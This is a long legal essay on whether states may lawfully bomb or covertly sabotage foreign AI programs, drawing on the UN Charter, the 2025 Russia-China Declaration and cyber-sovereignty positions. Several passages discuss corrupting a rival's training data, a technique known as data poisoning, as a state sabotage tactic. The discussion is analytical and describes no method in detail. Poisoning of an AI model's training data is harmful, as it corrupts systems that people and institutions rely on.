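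Russia's objection would again be the weaker one. Putin invoked much the same doctrine in September 2002, when he told the UN that Russia might act in self-defence against Chechen fighters in Georgia's Pankisi Gorge if Georgia failed to deal with them. States and scholars still disagree about whether the doctrine permits force against armed groups. Few of its supporters could extend it to a laboratory that has harmed no one, because they too require an actual or imminent armed attack.

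### Necessity and the risk of extinction

An attacker might instead admit that it was breaking a rule and plead that it had no choice. The UN's International Law Commission set out this defence of necessity in 2001, in Article 25 of its articles on state responsibility. A state may be excused for breaking an obligation if doing so was the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril", and if the breach did not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state or of the international community as a whole.

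No interest is more essential than human survival, and the peril need not be an attack, so the plea can cover accidents. The Commission accepted that some uncertainty about the future does not defeat the plea if the available evidence clearly establishes the peril. In 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over Danube dams, the International Court of Justice said that even a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable. There is also a precedent from 1967, when Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker wrecked in international waters, to burn off oil that threatened the British coast, and no government protested.

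The evidence of danger from AI is serious, but it falls well short of "certain and inevitable". Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. They call even a 10 per cent risk unacceptable. That is a good reason for governments to negotiate limits, but the evidence concerns the technology in general, not a particular data centre. A state also cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the danger, and the United States would struggle to meet that condition while its own companies were training comparable systems.

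The hardest obstacle is Article 26 of the same articles, under which necessity never excuses the breach of a peremptory norm. Some lawyers reply that the peremptory norm covers only aggression, so a small, precise strike might still be excusable. This is an attacker's best answer, and it gets some support from the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, which lets the Security Council disregard incidents that are not grave enough. But the same definition lists the bombardment of another state's territory as an example of aggression. The *Torrey Canyon* was an abandoned wreck outside any state's territory, so its bombing is a poor precedent for striking a working building inside another state.

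Paragraph 6 of the 2025 Declaration is more useful against a plea of necessity than against any claim of self-defence, because the two governments do not list necessity among the grounds for intervention. Their position is close to the mainstream view. Belgium pleaded necessity before the International Court of Justice in 1999 to defend the bombing of Yugoslavia, but the Court never ruled on the plea and hardly any government has repeated it.

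### A treaty the target never joined

Article XII of the draft treaty would allow action against states outside the coalition. Russia and China could answer by citing the 2025 Declaration's statement that treaties create no obligations for third states without their consent, and almost every lawyer would agree with them. The draft is also flawed because it permits action against a non-party that is developing superintelligence "in violation of" the treaty's articles, although a state cannot violate a treaty it has not joined.

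The parties to a treaty cannot give themselves a right to attack a state that has not joined it. A defender of Article XII would probably reply that it imposes nothing on outsiders, because the parties already have a right to defend themselves against superintelligence and the treaty only records their agreement on how to exercise it and their promise not to object to each other's strikes. In that case, the treaty adds nothing to the case against the outsider. If Article 51 permits the strike, the attacker does not need the treaty. If Article 51 does not permit it, the parties cannot authorize it, because they can waive only their own right to complain and not the victim's. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and all acquired nuclear weapons, yet no state gained a right to bomb them for staying out.

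Limits on AI could still become binding on all states, slowly through custom or faster through the Security Council. In 2004 the Council ordered every state to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups. In 2006 it ordered North Korea, which had announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to abandon its nuclear weapons. Russia and China voted for both resolutions. The Council could restrict advanced AI in the same way and authorise force to uphold the restrictions, if no permanent member vetoed it.

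States that did join would have agreed in advance to let others attack them, and it is doubtful whether a state can give that consent. In a 1960 treaty, Cyprus accepted that Britain, Greece and Turkey might each take action to restore its constitutional order. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded in 1974, and the Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void. A state can invite foreign forces onto its territory for a particular operation, but a standing permission it cannot withdraw is much harder to defend.

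Scher and colleagues would have China jointly lead the coalition, so it might not be the target of such a treaty. They would use economic sanctions on reluctant states if incentives failed. If China accepted that role and Russia stayed outside, Russia could quote the 2025 Declaration against its partner.

### Safety norms written by a few states

Russia and China are best prepared to answer the weakest of these arguments. A group of mostly Western governments might agree on standards for responsible AI development, such as outside testing or limits on automated research, and then treat a foreign laboratory that ignored them as a legitimate target. A careful lawyer would use the standards to measure reasonable care, without claiming that they bind outsiders, and would argue that a state neglects its duty to prevent harm abroad if its laboratories skip the tests that most others perform.

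This might help to prove a breach of that duty, which could justify a claim for compensation or countermeasures. It could not justify force, because a state may not bomb another over an ordinary breach of law, let alone a voluntary standard. Russia and China could quote paragraphs 5 and 11 of the 2025 Declaration, which deal with equality in making law and the use of the "rules-based order" as a pretext. They would be right, but a government seriously planning a strike would be unlikely to rest its case on voluntary standards.

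The two governments have already raised this objection about AI, although they were discussing who writes the rules, not military strikes. In May 2025 they called for the UN to play a central role in governing AI and stressed respect for national sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *China, Russia support UN's central role in AI governance* (2025). The Russian state outlet Sputnik put it more sharply in *Russia and China Move to Shape a Fairer Global AI Order* (2026), which contrasts their approach with control by "a small group of Western governments and tech giants".

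Putin and Xi returned to the subject in May 2026. Their clause on AI supports cooperation on its benefits and risks, and opposes its use by individual countries as a geopolitical tool to maintain hegemony, according to a summary by Friends of Socialist China. Russia also welcomed China's plan for a World AI Cooperation Organisation. China, Russia and 27 other states have since signed its founding agreement, according to a July article by China's ambassador to Moscow, Zhang Hanhui, which Xinhua reproduced. Zhang described the body as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI. Xinhua reported that the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said the agreement was signed on 16 July and presented the organisation as another way to build up developing countries' capacities.

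The 29 signatories make up about 15 per cent of the UN's membership, so Russia and China are also organising AI governance in a limited group. In the group's favour, Zakharova spoke of equal rights and narrowing the digital divide, not of policing outsiders. But an organisation that provides technical help would do little to protect a member's data centre from a missile attack.

The AI clause would not help a victim much either, because the presidents were objecting to what powerful states do with AI, not to attacks on AI programs. It might even help an attacker, because MAIM starts from the fear that one state will use AI to dominate the rest, and an American strategist could quote the clause to show that Moscow and Beijing share that fear. A victim would find more support in the statement's passage accusing some countries of trying to infringe others' sovereignty and hold back their economic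 and technological development. The presidents probably meant sanctions and export controls, but the words apply at least as well to bombing a laboratory.

Paragraph 22 of the 2025 Declaration is similar. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's text, the governments oppose using AI to interfere in other countries or jeopardise their sovereignty, and write that AI systems should be "human-centric, reliable, explainable" and ethical throughout their life cycle. A critic of a careless Chinese laboratory could hold Beijing to those words, although "should" makes them a goal rather than a legal duty.

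### A missile strike during a training run

Suppose a Chinese company is six weeks into training a model at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. American intelligence believes the finished model could take over most AI research and improve itself rapidly. Talks have stalled. One night the United States fires cruise missiles that destroy the building and a nearby substation and kill eleven technicians. It reports the strike to the Security Council as self-defence under Article 51.

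The strike is plainly a use of force, even though a private company owns the building, because Article 2(4) protects China's territory. The deaths and destruction probably also make it an armed attack, which would give China the same right of self-defence that the United States was claiming. China's right would also be limited, so if the United States had finished its attack and planned nothing more, a Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Virginia would look like an unlawful reprisal.

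Washington would have to show that a Chinese armed attack was imminent. Before one could happen, the training would have to succeed, the model would have to be as capable as the Americans feared, the Chinese government would have to obtain it, and someone would have to decide to use it against the United States. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the outcome of a training run is hard to predict, which would help to disguise sabotage. In a legal dispute, that unpredictability would weaken the attacker's case, because the attacker could not say with any confidence what the strike had prevented.

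The requirement of necessity also implies that the strike should achieve its aim, and it is not clear that it would. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. If the company kept recent copies elsewhere, it could continue training on other chips, and the strike would only have delayed the work. To do more, the United States would have to hit every site that could finish the training, and it would then have to defend a bombing campaign rather than a single strike.

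The strike would also have to comply with the law of armed conflict. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that a data centre is a military objective only if its present or intended use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. Training AI for an army can meet this test, but a contract between the owner and the army is not enough by itself. A data centre training a purely commercial model would therefore be a civilian object, and attacking it would be unlawful even if the United States had a valid claim of self-defence.

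The answer would change if American officials could prove that the Chinese army meant to use this model within days to wreck the American power grid, and that the United States had no other way to prevent it. The United States would then have a reasonable claim of anticipatory self-defence, and the data centre would probably be a military objective. The law does not give AI programs special protection, but it requires evidence of an attack, and a forecast of what a model might be able to do is not enough.

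An American veto would keep the Security Council from condemning the strike, so China would be writing mainly for other governments. Its best letter would be a short one that cites Article 2(4), quotes the words "if an armed attack occurs", and recalls the resolution on Osirak. It would end with the joint declarations, to show that China had accepted only the Charter's exceptions to the ban on force before it was attacked. This would have some value, because other states are more likely to believe a legal view that a government held before it needed it.

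### The data centres bombed in March 2026

States have bombed data centres, though not to stop anyone from developing AI. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, causing fires and power cuts. A strike in Bahrain damaged a third, perhaps by landing nearby. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, and Just Security reported that the Emirati sites were still disrupted on 11 March. Moffet and Travers report in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March.

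Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the Amazon sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Just Security objects that an attacker must establish that role before it strikes. There is no public evidence that American forces were using these buildings, and the Pentagon normally requires its cloud contractors to store data in the United States or on its own premises. Moffet and Travers think the Iranian strikes were probably war crimes. They say there is too little information to judge the strikes on Tehran, but warn that such attacks risk being indiscriminate.

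Many data centres serve hospitals, banks and armies at once. According to Just Security, the United States and Israel hold that military use makes the whole building a military objective, so an attacker need not weigh the loss of the civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross would have the attacker weigh that loss. Because American companies run much of the world's cloud computing and sell it to the Pentagon, the more permissive view leaves American data centres more exposed to attack than most.

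These analyses deal with how the war was fought. Just Security leaves aside the question the joint position addresses, which is whether Iran could lawfully use force against the Emirates and Bahrain at all. Iran had a strong claim to self-defence against the United States and Israel. To extend that claim to its neighbours, Iran would have to show that they had taken part in the attack, for instance by letting American aircraft use their territory for it. Even then, Iran would struggle to show that hitting a commercial data centre with no known military role was necessary to stop the attack.

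The rules that Russia and China have endorsed protect the Emirates as much as Iran, but in the passage on the war in their May 2026 statement, the presidents apply them only to the American and Israeli strikes. In the version published by Friends of Socialist China, they also ask the parties to return to talks and keep the conflict from spreading. That request may be meant partly for Iran, but it is not a legal judgement on Iran's drones. The passage doesn't mention the bombing of the Tehran data centres separately from its general verdict on the strikes. Condemning all attacks on civilian data centres would have annoyed Iran, but it would have given China something more specific to quote if a missile ever hit one of its own data centres.

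## 2021 to 2026: Arguments for covert sabotage of AI programs, and the answers to them

Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments that want to slow a rival's AI program to use insiders and hackers in secret, long before anyone fires a missile. The victim of secret sabotage has a harder legal case than the victim of an air strike. Almost every state accepts the ban on force, but the ban probably does not cover an operation that causes no physical damage or injury. The victim must then rely on the rule of non-intervention, whose limits are vague, or on sovereignty, which Britain does not accept as a separate rule for cyberspace.

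### Corn and Jensen's argument

Two American law professors, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, published the most direct legal argument for such sabotage in a 2024 book chapter, which they summarised in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. They see China's enormous data collection as an advantage because developers need large and accurate data sets to train AI systems. Corrupting the data can spoil a system trained on it, a technique known as data poisoning. Corn and Jensen ask whether the United States could lawfully do this to China, though they say they are not advocating it.

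They give up the justification that Scher and colleagues rely on. In their view, China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to be a use of force or an imminent armed attack against the United States, so Washington cannot claim self-defence. In most cases it is not a prohibited intervention either, and a state may take countermeasures only against a state that has wronged it. Without an earlier Chinese wrong to cite, Washington would have to show that the sabotage itself broke no rule.

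Corn and Jensen think data poisoning would probably not be a use of force. They say the same of most cyber operations, including many that disrupt a system or deny access to it. Even the Stuxnet attack on Iran is uncertain, because many lawyers call it a use of force but no state has done so. If the sabotage is not a use of force, there is no need to argue about how imminent a threat must be.

Corn and Jensen take non-intervention more seriously. They accept that corrupting data could be coercive enough to break the rule if the United States meant to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative. Where the data came from and how much they matter to AI development at the time would also count. But Corn and Jensen think a carefully designed operation could avoid breaking the rule.

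Finally, they argue that no rule of international law prohibits cyber sabotage as such, just as none prohibits espionage as such. They point out that states have long sabotaged one another in peacetime. German agents blew up munitions at Black Tom, in New York harbour, in 1916, before the United States entered the First World War. In the early 1980s, by their account, the United States supplied the Soviet Union with doctored software that led to a pipeline disaster.

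These examples only weakly support a legal conclusion. The United States pursued Germany over Black Tom for years, and a claims commission held Germany liable in 1939. Historians have questioned whether the pipeline explosion happened. A state that acts in secret and admits nothing also gives no evidence that it considers its actions legal.

### Whether a breach of sovereignty is unlawful

Corn and Jensen ask whether sabotage would break the rules on force and intervention, but not whether it would violate China's sovereignty. Their conclusion therefore assumes, without saying so, that interfering with computers in another state is lawful unless it amounts to force or coercion. If sovereignty is itself a rule that states can break, most of the operations they have in mind would be unlawful. Corn had defended this assumption openly in a 2017 article with Robert Taylor, which treated sovereignty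 as a principle behind other rules rather than a rule itself.

Britain agrees with Corn. The UK government's *Application of international law to states' conduct in cyberspace* (2021) says that any prohibition must be "clearly established" in custom or in a treaty that binds the states concerned. It says the general concept of sovereignty does not provide a sufficient or clear basis for a cyber rule that goes beyond non-intervention. The government repeated this a year later, according to CCDCOE's *National position of the United Kingdom (2022)*. The reasoning resembles that of the 1927 *Lotus* case, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice refused to presume restrictions on a state's independence.

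This reverses the usual roles in the dispute about the "rules-based order". Lavrov complains that Western governments accuse others of breaking rules that nobody can find. Here Britain asks for a specific rule, while China relies on a broad principle. British officials still use the phrase. In a 2022 speech, *International Law in Future Frontiers*, the UK Attorney General recalled the British view that the "rules-based international order extends to cyberspace". But they insist on strict law when deciding what Britain itself may do to foreign computers.

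The best precedent against the British view is the Corfu Channel case, which Britain brought against Albania over mines that had damaged two British warships. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the explosions, but also held that the Royal Navy had violated Albanian sovereignty in 1946 by sweeping mines from its waters without consent. The Court therefore treated sovereignty as something a state can breach. Britain can reply that states developed specific rules for land, sea and airspace over a long time and have not yet done so for computer networks. Chatham House (2019) takes a middle position, that state practice and legal conviction may in time produce a specific understanding of sovereignty in cyberspace.

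Many of Britain's allies disagree with it. According to CCDCOE, Norway holds that sovereignty is a primary rule, and that whether an operation breaches it depends on the operation's nature, the scale of the intrusion and its consequences. The African Union's 2024 common position is stricter, because it requires no minimum level of harm. The United States has avoided a clear choice. In 2021 it told the UN that remote operations on computers abroad are not unlawful in themselves, but that some might break the law even if they involve neither force nor intervention. So Corn and Jensen's premise is stronger than their government's official position.

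### What China and Russia have told the UN

China contradicts the premise. *China's Views on the Application of the Principle of Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, issued by the Chinese government in December 2021, calls sovereignty in cyberspace "a legally binding principle under international law". It treats infringing another state's control over infrastructure, activities or data in that state's territory as a wrongful act. Its examples include penetrating another state's networks without permission and disrupting or damaging infrastructure there. Data poisoning easily fits this description. The document sets no minimum level of harm, although under it, applying the principle to particular facts may require "certain contextualization".

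The paper also says that no state shall use information technology for espionage. Most lawyers think no general rule forbids espionage, and all the major powers practise it. The claim makes it easier for critics to dismiss the whole paper as a list of wishes. China would have a stronger case if it defended only the narrower claim that a state may not alter or disrupt computer systems on another state's territory.

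China came closer to protecting AI programs by name in July 2026, when its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026). The paper asserts that every country has the right to choose its own path of AI development. It also says that no country shall sabotage another's critical infrastructure by cyber means, and the sectors it lists include energy, finance and "defense science, technology and industry". A military AI laboratory would probably qualify, while a company training a chatbot might not. The right to choose a path of AI development is useful in an argument about non-intervention because it identifies AI policy as a matter for each state to decide.

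But this is China's paper, and Russia is not a party to it. The ministry's announcement, *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), also describes "digital sovereignty" as an important principle that China "now puts forward", wording that suits a proposal better than a description of existing law.

Russia has been more hesitant about applying existing law. In its 2021 submission to a group of UN experts, which appears in CCDCOE's *National position of the Russian Federation (2021)*, Russia accepted that the principles of the UN Charter and the Friendly Relations Declaration, including sovereign equality and non-interference, apply to "information space". But it said that states should not apply international law there automatically or by "simple extrapolation", since people can act anonymously online.

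On 15 May 2023, Russia sent the UN a plan for a treaty, together with Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria, as the United Nations' *Letter dated 15 May 2023* (2023) records. China was not a co-sponsor. The Russian government's *Updated Concept of the Convention of the United Nations* would have states refrain from force against one another's information infrastructure and would prohibit the use of information technology to infringe sovereignty. It thus proposes as a clause in a future treaty something that China says is already the law.

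### Paragraphs 21 and 22 of the 2025 Declaration

In paragraph 21 of the 2025 Declaration, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in English, the two governments reaffirm that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to information and communications technologies. They welcome the UN Convention against Cybercrime, ask for its early entry into force, and want an additional protocol covering more offences. They end by recognising that "further development of international law in this sphere is required".

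The Convention gives the victim of sabotage only limited help. According to the full title of Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against extremism*, Moscow wanted a treaty covering subversion and attacks on the authorities' reputation, but got one on hacking and fraud. Its parties must criminalise unauthorised access to computers and interference with data, so a hacker who corrupted training data would usually be breaking the law. But the Convention deals with prosecuting individuals and does not regulate what states may do to one another. A government that had ordered the sabotage would be unlikely to hand over its own officers.

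In paragraph 22 the governments oppose the use of these technologies, "in particular artificial intelligence technologies", to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation, intervene in other countries' internal affairs or jeopardise their sovereignty. The drafters were evidently thinking mainly of propaganda, and they treat AI as a possible weapon rather than a possible target. Still, a hacker who sabotages a training run uses information technology, and the sovereignty wording is broad enough to cover that. It would not cover an employee bribed by a foreign agency to damage equipment by hand. China would have to object to that under paragraph 9, which covers interference generally.

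The choice of verb weakens paragraph 22. In paragraph 9 the governments "condemn as a violation" of non-intervention any interference in another state's internal affairs, but in paragraph 22 they "oppose" certain uses of technology. They did not repeat China's 2021 statement that infringing sovereignty in cyberspace is a wrongful act. Russia may have been unwilling to go that far, though nobody has published the drafts. The two paragraphs also contain nothing on self-defence, countermeasures, critical infrastructure or the proof a state needs before it accuses another.

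### A training run that fails quietly

Suppose that, instead of using missiles, the United States secretly corrupts the data that a Chinese company is using to train a model in Inner Mongolia. Nobody is hurt and the building and chips are unharmed, but the finished model is much worse than its developers expected. The company spends four months and $100 million finding out why, and then tells the government in Beijing.

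Sabotaging one company's training run is very unlikely to be a use of force. Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, report that every state that has addressed the question decides whether a cyber operation is a use of force by looking at its consequences. They find wide agreement that substantial harm to people or extensive damage to objects is enough. France has left open the possibility that an operation without physical damage might count, and so has the Netherlands if the economic effects were very serious. The loss of one company's training run is far below that level.

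The answer could change if the sabotage later caused harm. Australia would consider indirect consequences that a state could reasonably expect, and Britain counts anticipated death and destruction when it assesses whether an operation is an armed attack. If the Americans knew that hospitals would use the corrupted model to set drug doses, and patients died, China could argue that the operation was a use of force. Corn and Jensen's conclusion is therefore strongest for a model that nobody relies on.

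China's argument about intervention is stronger than it first appears. An American lawyer would say that the operation did not coerce anyone, because China never knew about it and nobody demanded anything. But Chatham House defines coercion broadly enough to include depriving a state of its free will in order to "compel an outcome" in a matter reserved to it. Under that definition, if Washington imposed a result on China's AI policy, it did not need to make a demand. Corn and Jensen's own phrase about depriving China of a protected prerogative supports this reading. The lawyer would answer that the victim was a private company and that the government remained free to pursue any policy it liked.

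China could more easily argue that sabotage is unlawful intervention if the sabotage is part of a strategy like MAIM. MAIM is meant to make a rival state give up a bid for AI dominance, and such pressure on a government's choice is close to the classic idea of coercion. Sabotage that is never discovered is harder to call coercive, but it has no deterrent effect, so a government that followed MAIM would weaken its own defence against a charge of intervention.

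Even so, the law is unsettled. New Zealand told a UN meeting in July 2026 that states agree that coercive cyber operations are unlawful but have not agreed on when an operation becomes coercive, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Slowing a company's research is not much like Britain's examples of possible interventions, which are manipulating an election, destabilising a financial system and targeting essential medical services.

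Britain and China reach opposite conclusions on whether the operation violated sovereignty. In the British view, sovereignty is not a separate rule that can be broken, so the operation was lawful if it was not an intervention. In China's view, the Americans acted unlawfully when they entered the network without permission, and again when they altered the data. Norway's approach gives a less certain answer. In its checklist for such cases, the CCDCOE asks whether the operation stopped any equipment from functioning or interfered with inherently governmental functions. The chips kept working, and training a commercial model is not an inherently governmental function, so China would have to argue that a ruined model is itself a loss of function.

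The checklist also includes whether the foreign state's agents were physically present. The dispute about sovereignty matters most when the sabotage is remote. If American agents had entered the data centre to tamper with it, the ordinary rules on territory would apply, and the British argument about cyberspace would hardly help them.

China would then have to prove who did it. Suspicion would not be enough, since a training run can fail for many ordinary reasons. Russia has made this harder for any victim. Its proposed treaty would rule out blaming a state solely because an attack came from its territory or equipment, and in 2021 it asked states not to accuse one another in public without technical evidence. Britain holds that an accuser has no general legal duty to publish its evidence. As a victim, China would be better off under the British approach, because it could name the United States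 without revealing what its intelligence services had learned.

Whether China could take countermeasures depends on whether the operation violated its sovereignty. If the operation was unlawful, China could, for example, suspend an obligation under a trade treaty to make Washington stop or pay compensation. If China blamed the wrong state, its response would itself be unlawful. If the operation was lawful, China could respond only with lawful acts. By the same British reasoning, those would include secretly corrupting an American laboratory's data, so American companies would be no better protected than Chinese ones.

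China's strict rule could also help Washington justify sabotage. If every unauthorised entry into a foreign network is a wrongful act, then so is a Chinese theft of an American company's AI models, and Washington could present its sabotage as a countermeasure. The theft would be the earlier wrong that Corn and Jensen could not find. A serious objection is that a countermeasure must aim to make the wrongdoer comply with the law, and China could not respond to pressure it did not know about. Britain says that a state need not always give notice beforehand, but a state that never reveals the measure is probably not trying to induce compliance.

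### Silence on self-defence and countermeasures

Russia and China have resisted efforts to spell out how the law of self-defence applies in cyberspace. Since 2004 a series of UN expert groups has discussed the law on cyber operations. The groups can adopt a report only by consensus, which Schmitt and Pakkam say left them able to do little more than acknowledge that key rules apply. The group that finished in 2017 produced no report. Cuba's expert publicly objected to draft language on self-defence, countermeasures and the law of armed conflict. Western officials said Russia and China had also opposed it, though neither explained its reasons as fully as Cuba did.

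Experts from both countries joined the 2021 consensus that the UN Charter applies "in its entirety", which must include the right of self-defence in Article 51. They have said little about when Article 51 applies. In October 2021 China asked states to handle the law on going to war "with prudence", according to CCDCOE's *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)*. According to EU Cyber Direct, China is reluctant to settle how self-defence and state responsibility work online because its officials fear that such discussion legitimises cyber conflict and turns cyberspace into a "new battlefield".

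In June 2021 Russia's Mission to the UN accused Western governments of interpreting the law to permit force in the digital domain and then presenting their national views as a global consensus. The fear behind this accusation is reasonable. If a cyberattack can count as an armed attack, the victim may legally respond with missiles, and that rule most benefits governments with strong militaries and good intelligence.

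This concern also led Russia to make its most explicit statement against preventive action. In *Statement by Vassily Nebenzia*, an address to an informal meeting of Security Council members in August 2020, Russia's ambassador rejected the "notorious concept" of "preventive military cyber strikes", saying it rested on a flawed reading of an "alleged right" to self-defence in cyberspace. A lawyer arguing against a preventive cyberattack on a Russian AI program could quote this to more effect than anything in the 2025 Declaration. But Nebenzia did not explain the correct reading, and eighteen months later he delivered Russia's notice that it was acting in self-defence against a danger that was still developing in Ukraine.

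CCDCOE's *Self defence* records that Brazil accepts self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack, including a digital one, and says that "preventive self-defense" has no basis in the UN Charter or in custom. China could make its own position clear simply by adopting both points, without contradicting anything it has said in public. A 2022 commentary in the state-owned China Daily argued instead that states should recognise preventive self-defence in cyberspace as legitimate. It was not a government statement and has little legal weight, but an American lawyer could usefully quote it.

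### What the demand for new law concedes

Another part of Nebenzia's speech is even more useful to a saboteur. He said that states had no agreed notion of sovereignty in the information space, and that once they had adopted new rules of behaviour, they would "take up an obligation" to refrain from attacking critical infrastructure. The natural inference is that they had no such obligation in 2020, which strongly supports Corn and Jensen's argument.

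Russia has repeated the point less bluntly. At the UN meeting of July 2026, its delegate said that the unusual features of digital space "do not allow automatic and full application" of existing law. Lazari (2025), of the Russian foreign ministry's academy, finds in *Qualification of Cyberattacks as "Use of Force" or "Act of Aggression"* that the law gives no definitive answer on when a cyberattack counts as force. China's delegate said that Russia's proposed convention could serve as a very good basis for discussion. Lawfare warns that a new treaty could cast doubt on the law that already applies, and suspects Russia of wanting to restrain Western technology while evading the limits itself.

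States that call for new law are not always conceding a gap in existing law, because treaties often restate or clarify existing duties. Brazil told the same meeting that existing law and a future special treaty do not contradict each other. China can use this defence because it said in 2021 that sovereignty already binds states in cyberspace, but Russia cannot use it convincingly because it told the Council that nobody had agreed what sovereignty means there. The gap also hurts Russia and China more than it would hurt Britain's critics in Norway, since Britain argues that a prohibition must be clearly established, and Russia has said for years that this one is not.

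### Accusations against Russia and China

Both governments also face accusations of doing what they condemn. At the July 2026 meeting, Ukraine accused a permanent member of the Council, plainly Russia, of systematic malicious cyber activity as part of its war. France regretted that the strongest supporters of a new treaty were violating existing law. In 2018, Britain and the United States blamed Russia's military for NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and caused billions of dollars in damage. The Cipher Brief's *The UN Cybercrime Convention Is Digital Solidarity's First Real Test* accuses Russia of sheltering criminal hackers and sometimes directing them, although Russia's proposed treaty would forbid states from using such intermediaries.

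American agencies said in 2024 that a group they call Volt Typhoon, working for the Chinese state, had hidden in American energy, water and transport networks so it could disrupt them in a crisis. China denies this. If the Americans are right, China broke its own 2021 rule just by entering those networks, though under the British view entry alone might not be unlawful.

The denials help China and Russia somewhat, because when a state hides or denies conduct without claiming a right to it, lawyers can treat this as a sign that the state accepts the rule against it. But states also deny spying, which most lawyers do not consider unlawful in itself, so a denial may show only that a government was embarrassed. A public protest that named the act and the rule would be better evidence. A victim that wanted to build a rule against sabotaging AI programs would have to protest this way every time,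 even when it had no hope of proving who was responsible.

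## If Russia or China acted first against a foreign AI program

MAIM predicts that the state falling behind will sabotage the leader, and in late 2026 American companies lead. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence in a desert compound that satellites could easily watch, and write that China would not sit idle while the United States finished it. Russia is further behind and might feel the same pressure.

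*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that such fears could cause a war even if AI never gave anyone a decisive advantage. It also reports that researchers disagree sharply about how likely a preventive attack is, with Hendrycks and colleagues among those who think it most likely. Beijing might not be reassured that American laboratories are private companies. The paper cites research showing that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program as a sign of American state power.

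Neither government has publicly proposed attacking an American AI program, so the legal case either might make has to be inferred from what it has written about other subjects.

### Self-defence against an American lead

In paragraph 6 of the 2025 Declaration, Russia and China accepted the use of force in self-defence but did not define self-defence. Either could bomb an American data centre, call it self-defence and stay within the paragraph's wording. China might use Schmitt's argument and claim that stopping the training run was its last chance to protect its nuclear deterrent. But it would face the same objection as Washington, that training a model is not evidence of a plan to attack.

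American lawyers would cite China's own earlier statements against it. Julian Ku, in *How China's Views on the Law of Jus ad Bellum Will Shape...* (2017), quotes a 2005 position paper in which China wrote that Article 51 "should neither be amended nor reinterpreted" and accepted force without the Security Council's approval only for "self-defense under armed attack". *The Chinese Approach to Jus ad Bellum in International Law and Cyberwarfare* (2024) finds that China keeps close to the Charter's text on how grave an attack must be, when a state may respond and against whom.

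In February 2026, China also rejected a Japanese claim about the use of force that was arguably stronger than China's own would be. Japanese law allows force when an armed attack on a close partner creates a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan, and Japanese leaders had linked this phrase to Taiwan. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement Delivered by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (2026) calls the idea "legally untenable". China could fairly reply that Fu objected mainly because Taiwan is Chinese territory, where no other state may intervene. But Japan's test requires that an armed attack has already occurred, and a Chinese strike on a laboratory would not meet that requirement.

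China would do better to keep its strict reading and claim that an armed attack had already occurred, for instance because American AI systems had shut down Chinese power stations. It used a similar label in 1979, when it called its invasion of Vietnam a "self-defensive counterattack". China would need evidence of the attack. EU Cyber Direct reports that China has maintained that the application of self-defence in cyberspace remains unclear, so it would also have to explain why it now found the law clear enough to act on.

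Russia would contradict itself less, because its February 2022 notification already treated a developing danger as grounds for self-defence. But few governments accepted that claim. In a declaration with Belarus that the United Nations (2025) circulated, Russia also tied the self-defence exception expressly to Article 51, which it did not do with China. An opponent could therefore ask Moscow to identify the armed attack. Russia would probably answer that Article 51 preserves an "inherent" right that predates the Charter and is broader than its text, as American lawyers often argue.

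Both governments would also have to explain their May 2026 complaint about "pre-emptive and preventive missile strikes". They could accurately say that they had not called such strikes unlawful, but that would be an embarrassing defence for two states that had spent years presenting themselves as guardians of the Charter.

Russia or China could avoid writing a letter to the Security Council by sabotaging the program secretly. Russia could defend the sabotage with Corn and Jensen's argument, since it has told the UN that states have not agreed on what sovereignty means in the information space. China could not, because its 2021 paper on cyberspace condemns unauthorised entry and espionage, and sabotage would probably require both. China could plead special circumstances, but this would support the finding in *The New Chinese Doctrine of Non-Intervention* (2025) that its version of the non-intervention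 rule changes with who is interfering with whom, and why.

### Indivisible security

Indivisible security is the claim that no state may strengthen its security at another's expense. The idea comes from European diplomacy. The United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other countries recognised the "indivisibility of security in Europe" in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. In Istanbul in 1999, the OSCE's members promised not to strengthen their own security at the expense of others. According to War on the Rocks, NATO also used the phrase in its strategies of 1991 and 1999, where it helped to tie American security to Europe's.

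Russia used the principle of indivisible security to complain about NATO. PISM's *Contested Interpretations of the Indivisibility of Security* finds the principle in Russia's 2009 proposal for a European security treaty and in the draft agreements it gave the United States and NATO in December 2021. *A Letter From Moscow* (Kühn 2022) describes the letter Lavrov sent after these drafts, which criticised the alliance's use of the term. PISM calls Russia's approach highly selective. In Istanbul the same governments had also affirmed that every state may choose its own alliances, a commitment Russia tends to leave out.

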